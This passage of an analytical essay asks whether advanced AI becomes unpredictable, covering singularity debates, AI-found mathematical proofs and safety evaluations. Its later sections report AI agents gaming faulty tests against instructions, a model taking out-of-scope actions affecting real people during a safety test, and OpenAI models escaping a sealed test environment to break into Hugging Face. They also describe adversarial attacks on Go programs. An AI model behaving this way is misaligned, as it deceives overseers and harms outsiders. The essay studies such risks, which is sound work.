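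Vinge was especially wary of Yudkowsky's contribution to the same exchange. Yudkowsky, who later became much more pessimistic, argued that the singularity was good and that it happened to every intelligent species. Vinge wanted to agree, but he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had paired a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true. The pairing is persuasive because people can believe they are on both the right side and the winning side. Vinge added that both claims are sometimes true, and that people would have to compare events with the scenarios they had imagined.

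### Transformationalists and skeptics

In May 2023, many prominent AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" as a reason to act. Fisher and Severini object that this made the experts sound united. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI would be good or bad, and about whether it will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini examine the second question.

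They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each camp by how much its members claim to know:

- Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. Kurzweil, for instance, calls the singularity humanity's "destiny".
- Weak transformationalists think it is likely. Bostrom made it conditional on technical progress continuing and on superintelligence being possible.
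- Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but use different models, as Modis does when he fits S-curves in place of Kurzweil's exponentials.
- Strong skeptics think that such forecasts are impossible or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

Fisher and Severini argue that the weak transformationalists depend on the strong ones more than they realise. In his 2014 book, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and used surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied. People who had learned to expect the singularity from Kurzweil's books could therefore turn up in Bostrom's evidence as independent experts. This is a good reason to distrust the surveys,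 although we can't tell from it how far wrong they were.

According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, openly or not, and science can't prove any of the answers:

1. Can something that isn't biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
2. Over what length of time can anyone sensibly study and predict technological change?
3. Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up? If they do, progress accelerates towards a singularity. If they only keep pace, growth is steady, and if they fall behind, it stagnates.

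I think they are too quick to call these questions non-technical. A forecaster needs to know what a machine can do, but doesn't need to settle whether it is "really" intelligent. Fisher and Severini reported a worry that AI trained on human work might only reproduce what people already do. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that worry. The question about bottlenecks is roughly whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort, which is hard to measure but still a matter of fact.

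The question about time periods depends more on judgement. For example, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72%. Use in the United States later reached about 92%. His curve looked reasonable for the years he had data on, and he admitted that later data could change its shape.

### How belief in a race can start one

Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

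Suppose two companies are deciding whether to spend $10 billion each on a race for a prize worth $100 billion, and each would have an even chance of winning. If both think there is a 10% chance that the prize exists, each expects to win $5 billion on average, and neither enters. Then a book convinces them that the chance is 30%. Each now expects to win $15 billion, so both enter. The book may have contained no new evidence, but it led to $20 billion of research, which might well produce what the book predicted.

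Fear can have the same effect as greed. A government that would prefer nobody to build superintelligence may still start a programme if it believes a rival is about to succeed. In 1998 Vinge sketched a story in which two states, each convinced that whoever builds superintelligence first will win for good, spy on one another with better and better technology. The race speeds up until it comes down to a few hours in which both sides take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". Part of the danger comes from the belief that being first is decisive, and that belief would be just as dangerous if it were mistaken.

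People can also make money from such predictions. *AI Apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), a news story about the technology industry's religious language, reports that Altman has called AI "magic intelligence in the sky". Geraci told Fauria that what was "once very weird" is now almost everywhere. He said the fantasy had not made anybody much money twenty years earlier, but Altman now had a financial incentive to say that AGI was just around the corner. This incentive is a reason to discount a chief executive's predictions of when AGI will arrive, though they may still be right.

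### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

Sociologists have long studied this kind of effect. The standard example, from Robert Merton in 1948, is a bank run. A healthy bank might owe its customers $100 million, with $10 million held in cash and the other $90 million lent out. On a normal day, only a few customers want their money, so the bank has enough cash to pay them. Then a false rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, and everyone asks for their money at once. To raise cash, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, and buyers offer only 70% of their value. The bank ends up with $73 million and can't repay everyone, so the rumour has come true because people acted on it.

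A customer who knows the rumour is false can also sensibly join the queue if they expect other people to believe it. Likewise, a company can join an AI race without believing in the singularity because it expects its investors and rivals to believe in it.

"Performativity" is a broader term for cases where a description changes the thing it describes. In a well-known example from the 1970s, many option traders began using a new formula to work out what an option should cost. They bought options priced below the formula's result and sold those priced above it, which moved market prices closer to the formula's results.

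Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how this happens with new technology. A promise can attract money, recruits and favourable laws years before anyone has a working product. Sandberg observed in 1998, for example, that the chip industry's own expectations were one of the forces behind Moore's law. If every chipmaker expects its rivals to double the number of transistors in two years, each has to plan for the same goal, and suppliers build their equipment to match. The trend that Kurzweil extended into the future was therefore partly the result of companies trying to keep up with it.

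Sandberg also thought the expectations could weaken. If engineers missed a target by ten years, companies might lose interest or switch to using many processors at once instead of making single ones faster. A self-fulfilling trend can last for decades and still end when people stop believing in it or the physics gets too hard.

Some people have deliberately used forecasts to shape events. In 1998, Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and explained that the date was a target, not a prediction. The singularity did not happen by then.

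### Jedlička's social singularity

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks expectations alone could cause a break in history. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI, with each change making the next one worse and almost nobody fighting back. He finds this lack of resistance unlikely. In the 1810s, English textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and in the 1830s farm labourers did the same to threshing machines. The people whom AI might replace are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

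He defines a "social singularity" as a sharp break in society caused by the expectation that the technological singularity is approaching. It occurs when people's reactions become powerful enough to redirect how companies and governments develop AI. An ordinary protest or a delayed law would not be enough. The reactions can come long before the technology does, or even if it never arrives.

Jedlička describes several ways that belief in a coming singularity could shape events. People might speed up AI development because they think it will save them or because they fear losing a race. They might also become so alarmed that they stop it, which would make the prediction of a singularity self-defeating. Or those who warn of it might be ignored, like Cassandra in the Greek myth, and the singularity would happen anyway. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend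 on the industry, and radicals who have lost their work or independence because of it.

People's beliefs about AI could matter more in such a conflict than what AI has actually done. Jedlička points out that if a company makes bad decisions and then fires a thousand people, the public may blame AI, and the blame is what counts politically. His historical model is Marxism. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and his followers used the prediction to organise one. Marx's opponents organised as well, so the theory changed the society it described through both groups.

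Jedlička does not say how large a reaction has to be to count as a social singularity, so one could call the technology firms' huge spending on AI either the beginning of one or an ordinary investment boom. His examples of resistance are good evidence that people will resist, but much weaker evidence that resistance will change the outcome, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and the machines spread anyway.

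### When the forecast is one of the inputs

If Jedlička is right, the future before the threshold is hard to predict because predictions can change what happens, even without superhuman minds. Predicting an eclipse doesn't affect the Moon, but a famous forecaster who predicts an AI disaster may influence the government's response, which may affect whether the disaster happens.

Suppose that a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts. The government will act only if a trusted forecaster publishes a figure of at least 50%. Any figure of 50% or more then makes the real chance 10%, and any lower figure makes it 80%, so every figure the forecaster could publish is wrong. This is true even if the forecaster understands the situation perfectly. They could make an accurate forecast by keeping it private, but then it wouldn't help anybody.

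A gentler response would make an accurate forecast possible. If the government does more as the published figure rises, so that the real chance is 90% minus 0.8 times that figure, a forecast of 50% is exactly right. Bank runs have the opposite problem, since more than one forecast can be right. There will be a run if everyone expects one and none if nobody does, so knowing all about the bank's finances does not tell us which will happen.

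This also makes old warnings hard to judge. A disaster may have failed to arrive because the warning was unfounded or because people listened to it. Anyone who credits the warning has to show what people did differently because of it. Von Foerster wanted his doomsday formula to encourage birth control, but he could claim little credit for the slowdown in population growth if families shrank mostly because people had grown richer.

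The timing of a social break is especially hard to foresee. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose model of a riot explains why. In the model, a hundred people are in a square. One will riot without any encouragement, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine. Each person who joins triggers the next, until all hundred are rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter instead needs to see two, the first person riots alone. An opinion poll would find the two crowds almost identical.

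Public feeling about AI could behave like this. If so, experts might track it carefully for years and still fail to predict when a strike will spread or a parliament will vote to close the data centres. Jedlička accepts that society might follow one of the gradual scenarios for a long time before such an interruption.

### How far a belief can shape a machine

A sceptic might ask whether any of this tells us about AI or only about the people who discuss it. Belief in the elixir of life kept alchemists at work for centuries without producing one. Enthusiasm can attract funding for a data centre, but it doesn't affect whether the next improvement in AI will be harder to find than the last. However persuasive the story is, investors will eventually notice if progress reaches a real limit.

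Studying the singularity as a story can't replace the other views of what lies beyond the threshold, but it is compatible with most of them. Geraci could be right about why people find Kurzweil persuasive, and Vinge could also be right that nobody can understand a greater mind. This approach can help explain who builds advanced AI, how soon they try and how much risk they accept. Geraci found that apocalyptic hopes about AI had influenced even government research funding, long before the recent AI boom.

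Beliefs can also affect what kind of AI people build, because early choices are often hard to reverse. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a fight between railway companies by choosing a standard track width, which later engineers had to follow. Jedlička expects early decisions about training data, safety rules and who may use a model to have similarly lasting effects on later systems. A company that thinks a rival is a few months from the threshold may skip tests it would otherwise have run, and then use the untested system to help build the next one.

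## Does greater capability make AI less predictable?

Greater capability makes AI easier to predict on some tasks. A weak language model might give almost any answer when asked to multiply 17 by 24, but a strong one will answer 408, so anyone who can do the multiplication can predict the strong model better. Vinge's argument implies that people will find AI harder to predict as it surpasses them, but greater capability has this effect only when the system can find answers or actions that the forecaster can't.

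### Foreseeing, understanding and checking

People can mean several things when they say that a machine is beyond them:

- They can't **foresee** what it will do.
- They can't **understand** afterwards why it worked.
- They can't **check** whether it is right.

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. They might search for several minutes without success. If a computer gives them 83 and 97, they can check the answer in seconds even though they didn't foresee it. They might also come to understand the answer later, if they notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

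Vinge's comparison with animals holds only if people could never understand what the AI had done, as a rabbit can never understand a mortgage. A surprising result that people can understand the next day fits better with Hanson's view that foresight fades gradually. The most dangerous situation would be one in which people couldn't check the AI's results, because they would have to either trust the machine or ignore it.

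### The mathematics of 2026

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about rules that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The numbers can be complex, which allows square roots of negative numbers. The conjecture says that if a person can always work out the exact input from the output and a good enough hint about roughly what the input was, they can also do it without the hint.

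In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this is false. He had found a counterexample with the company's Fable model, and posted it on X in the casual style that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes for its title. The rule turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
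- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output alone isn't enough to tell which input produced it. For the second input, for example, the last line is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is 0. Another short calculation confirms that the rule meets the conjecture's condition. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that independent computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

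The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He said it could be checked extremely quickly, but thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a rule because about 1,300 terms have to cancel at once.

Tao's post, dated the day after the announcement, also explains most of why the counterexample works, which can seem miraculous. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into one factor and a pair in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone. The counterexample uses this fact, which is why three inputs share an output. Someone who knows roughly which factor stood alone can tell the three cases apart, and this rough knowledge is the hint in the conjecture. Tao did not find the reasons one step works completely satisfying. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian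 Conjecture*, explain which terms appear in the formula but not their coefficients.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs if neighbours are one unit apart, and some other arrangements have more. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model proved that it can grow faster than that. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

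The invariant subspace problem is more abstract. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, and the plane through its equator turns within itself. Mathematicians call such parts invariant subspaces. For decades they had asked whether every well-behaved transformation of a Hilbert space, a certain infinite-dimensional space, has one. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude published a paper constructing a transformation that has none. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research") (Antipov, 2026) reports that the paper is five pages long.

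*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check of the formal version of the counterexample, which passed three proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for a wider class of spaces, and proof checkers can't establish whether a correct proof answers the intended question.

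All three results surprised people, who could then check them and follow at least much of the reasoning. This is good evidence against the strongest version of Vinge's view, at least for AI as capable as the systems of 2026. It also partly supports Yudkowsky's idea that people can predict an outcome without predicting the method. But a chess fan can be confident that the stronger player will win, whereas nobody could have been confident that Claude would settle the invariant subspace problem. Companies also mostly announce successes, so the public doesn't know how many other problems the same models failed to solve.

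Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of test, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. But if an AI system recommends a new drug or tax, people may need years of trials to find out whether it was right, and by then they may have acted on many more of its recommendations.

### Proofs that computers can check and nobody can read

A bigger result in November 2026 was much harder to follow. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in their communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and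 several independently written checkers had accepted it.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an ordinary written version would fill about 60,000 pages, which would take more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day.

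This is the closest that the mathematics of 2026 comes to Vinge's wall. But a long proof isn't necessarily deep. Alpöge first gave the length as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that most of the real proof was probably unnecessary. People also write proofs that are hard to absorb. Klainerman says the proof of his own results on the stability of black holes is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that reveals how it works.

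Understanding of a proof can also come later, from someone else. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Klainerman notes that people have essentially forgotten this proof and remember the work of Évariste Galois, who showed soon afterwards that whether an equation can be solved with such a formula depends on the symmetries of its solutions. A person, an AI system or the two together might similarly explain the Riemann proof later.

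Sometimes nobody understands a result because nobody has tried to. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. They expected such authors to be unable to answer basic questions after a talk. For the 2027 conference, they therefore limited each author to five submissions and required a video with every paper.

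Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear in the recording and give the talk, which should last 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The two previous conferences had each attracted about 800 submissions. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, but STOC received 1,665.

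The new rules make sense only if authors who make the effort can usually explain what an AI system has found, so the STOC statement is weak evidence that AI has passed the limits of the human mind. But it is good evidence that the share of results that somebody understands can fall, even if people could understand each one. If AI produces a hundred good theorems in the time an expert needs to study one, most of mathematics could consist of results that nobody understands.

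### Move 37 and what players learned

A move can be very hard to predict without coming from a more capable player. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one. In the game Lee won, he played a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, and the program responded badly.

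Go players improved by studying the games of AlphaGo and its successors. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and tried new ones more often. Some may have memorised the programs' moves, but the new moves were also better than before, which suggests that players had learned something more general.

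Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this more directly with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They looked inside it for concepts that appeared in its games but not in human ones, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

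The experiment had only four players, and practice may explain some of their improvement. It also couldn't show that people can learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers threw out any concept they couldn't teach to a machine. But it does show that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge.

Programs much stronger than any person have also lost in ways that almost nobody expected. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go system. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. A human expert then learned to use the same method without a computer's help. It is therefore less safe to predict that the more capable player will win when an opponent can search for its weaknesses.

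### Agents that saw others cheat

An AI system can surprise people with its answer to a problem they set, such as a mathematical result or a chess move. It can also surprise them in a different way, by breaking the rules it was supposed to follow.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program would always fail. Agents were instructed not to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and gave the wrong answer needed to pass it.

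Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment with three OpenAI models varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
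|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching the cheat did not always prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

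Tests of single agents can mislead about how a group will behave. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one cheats is 25% in a team of four and 69% in a team of sixteen. If the others can all see that agent cheat and copy it, a company that expected about one of its sixteen agents to cheat might find that all sixteen do.

These results suggest that it is hard to predict AI systems from their goals. The agents had the same training and the same rule against cheating, but their behaviour depended heavily on what they had just seen. Someone who watched an agent work honestly by itself and concluded that it wanted to follow the rules would have predicted the teams' behaviour very badly.

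These results are much weaker evidence for Vinge. Vaid predicted that acceptance would encourage copying, because psychologists had already found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do it with approval. Part of the effect came from one sentence that told agents how the system accepted work. With that sentence added, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, so a company could have discovered much of the problem without building a team of agents, if it had thought to include the sentence.

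Cheating did not clearly rise with capability. The effect also appeared in two small open models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks involved programming, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

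### What safety tests can rule out

Developers test models before release partly to find out what the models might do in the world. In nine of 43 runs of a British government safety test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

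Rare behaviour is hard to predict even when it isn't mysterious. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task in a thousand. A hundred test runs would have a 90% chance of missing this, but a million users with one task each would see it about a thousand times. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

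Tests can also become too easy. When Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. But it judged that the model was roughly on the existing trend. Evaluators could therefore predict a new model's general level fairly well without knowing everything it could do, which fits the view that foresight declines gradually and varies by subject.

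Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". This can happen even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Suppose a model must get all twenty steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will finish the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it will finish about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. The ability would seem to appear suddenly to someone who recorded only finished tasks, but they could have predicted it by measuring accuracy on single steps.

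In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act on aims their developers didn't intend) to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still argued that the risk was low in its August 2026 report, which covered more capable models. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

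The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

Their reasoning implies that safety forecasts will become less reliable as capability grows, even if the models themselves don't become any stranger. A parent doesn't need to know what a toddler wants to do with the car keys, because the toddler can't drive, but does need to know something about a teenager's intentions. Similarly, people don't need to know a weak AI system's goals to predict that it won't cause a catastrophe, but they do for a system that could cause one.

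In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. The horizon may be this short because prediction has a permanent limit, as Vinge would expect, or just because the science is young, and the safety tests of 2026 can't show which explanation is right.

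### What would settle more

Researchers could learn more by forecasting the behavior of a series of models. Before each release, forecasters who had studied the earlier models would record how likely the new one was to act in particular ways in given situations. The questions would need to cover specific actions as well as final outcomes, and to include groups of agents. The situations would have to stay the same across models, since otherwise accuracy might fall only because people were giving the newer models harder work.

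One simple way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% for something that happened would score 0.01, while one who always says 50% would score 0.25 without knowing anything about the model.

If Vinge is right, forecasters' scores on both outcomes and actions should drift towards 0.25 or worse as models improve, and extra research should hardly help. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect forecasters who know a model's goals to keep scoring well on outcomes, even as their scores on actions get worse. Hanson would expect some subjects to remain much easier to forecast than others, and more study to improve the scores. A sudden collapse in scores between one model and the next, on the same questions, would be evidence for a threshold.

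The proofs offer another test because mathematicians can keep trying to explain them. If they found a readable argument inside the Riemann proof within a few years, that would be evidence against a wall. If specialists studied it for decades with the best AI tutors and still couldn't explain why the hypothesis was true, Vinge's comparison with the rabbit would look much stronger.

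## Has a threshold been crossed?

Some AI company leaders say the singularity is close or has already begun. They seldom define the word, so it is hard to tell what would prove them wrong. The threshold at which AI can do the work of improving AI is easier to check for, because companies and outside evaluators have started to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What Altman and Musk said

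In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought that companies were close to building superintelligence and that scientists had already made the least likely discoveries needed to build it. Researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though no system was yet rewriting its own code unaided. He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

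No point on a smooth exponential curve stands out as a horizon or a "knee". If a quantity doubles every year, then at any point on the curve, the next year will add as much as the quantity's present size, and the past year will have added half of it. Progress could still be smooth and have passed a horizon if Altman meant a point of no return, since a traveller falling into a very large black hole notices nothing special at the horizon, but he did not explain why people could no longer turn back.

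Altman also predicted that beyond this horizon, in the 2030s, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but he found it hard even to imagine what they would have discovered by 2035. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that people plausibly did such things in 10,000 BCE, so the forecast amounts to little more than saying that they will be alive. He also disputed Altman's observation that the world was "much less weird" than one might expect so close to superintelligence, arguing that the world becomes weird when something is built, not when people are close to building it. If he is right, the calm of 2025 was not evidence that the singularity would be gentle.

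A year later, Altman went further, saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a security test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, replied to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity", without defining the term.

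Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman said "we are on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast released on 6 December 2026. His statement of June 2025 is vague enough to fit most definitions, but those of July and December are hard to reconcile. In December, he said that current models were "obviously capable of net new discovery". He also described full recursive self-improvement as a button that people had yet to push, and wanted limits on AI so that people could still predict the future.

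| Meaning of "singularity" | "In the singularity" (July) | "On the eve" (December) |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build better AI | Fits | Too late, since this had begun by 2025 |
| AI makes new discoveries | Fits | Too late, by Altman's own account |
| AI improves itself without people | Too early | Fits |
| People can't predict what comes next | Too early, if limits can still prevent it | Fits |

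Altman made both remarks in conversation, so they may express a mood more than a considered view, which would make them weak evidence that anything in particular happened in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez also points out that because Altman expects the transformation to begin while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, anyone who agrees can treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived.

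### Two objections from July

Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in the singularity, AI would escape people's control and would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. OpenAI's models had left their test environment, but they were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

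Jackson is right that the break-in doesn't show that AI has become independent. But his second condition is stricter than Good's. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to surpass people at intellectual work, including the design of machines. Omohundro's chess robot also had a goal that its designers had chosen, and he expected it to break into other computers anyway. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a small example of what he feared. So AI could get out of control, or improve very quickly, without choosing its own goals.

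In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) use a definition of the singularity that they attribute to Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. The two University of Sydney academics argue that current AI does neither. Once a company has trained a model, its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make a smarter one, people have to start another training run, with data they have selected and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter accept that models help with this work, for example by generating training data or writing code, but only as part of a process that people begin.

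Fixed weights don't rule out the process Good described, in which a machine designs its successor and doesn't need to change itself, just as a lathe can cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. Having a person start each training run also matters little. If AI did everything else in a month, the person's few minutes of work would hardly slow the process. The important questions are how much of the work AI does and whether progress speeds up as a result, and we can't determine either from the design of a single model.

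Riemer and Peter also deny that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at some things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a good objection to the claim that AI has "surpassed" people, but it is less of a problem for the idea of a threshold, which usually concerns one kind of work. An AI system that could do everything an AI laboratory needs might start a runaway loop even if it still failed at simple tasks outside that work.

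### Limits to keep the future predictable

In the December interview, Altman said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do. He expected AI to invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps even space elevators or tiny robots. He thought the order of these inventions would probably be "very unpredictable", but said the trend "seems certain".

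He then proposed that governments cap AI's intelligence relative to human intelligence. He feared that people would otherwise no longer be able to "make good predictions about the future" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He added that things people can't understand may also be harder for them to control. He called himself a natural accelerationist and found this conclusion difficult to accept, but he was not very confident that people could allow full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong.

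This is close to not crossing the threshold, which Vinge thought competition would make impossible. Altman's answer is that all AI companies should have the same limits.

A week before the interview, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman suggested capping how much smarter than people AI can become. In the interview, Altman also wanted to limit how fast AI improves itself. A speed limit would help if people can understand new models but need time to do it. For example, if evaluators need six months to learn how a model behaves and a new one arrives every two months, they will always be about three models behind. Slower releases would let them catch up. But if Vinge is right that people could not understand some minds however long they studied them, only a cap on intelligence would keep the future predictable.

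Regulators would find it hard to say where the cap lies, because AI is far ahead of people in some subjects and behind them in others. They would need either a separate cap for each subject or an overall score, and intelligence has no natural unit. Altman thinks people will get smarter too, so he doesn't expect the cap to last forever. A cap defined relative to people would rise with them, much as Kurzweil hoped that enhanced humans would keep up with their machines.

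Limits on particular models may also just move the work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after seeing preliminary signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in one type of training, the computing power used for Astra models fell by 59% during the week after the restrictions. But researchers gave more computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

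### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its evaluators studied the company's data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

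The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

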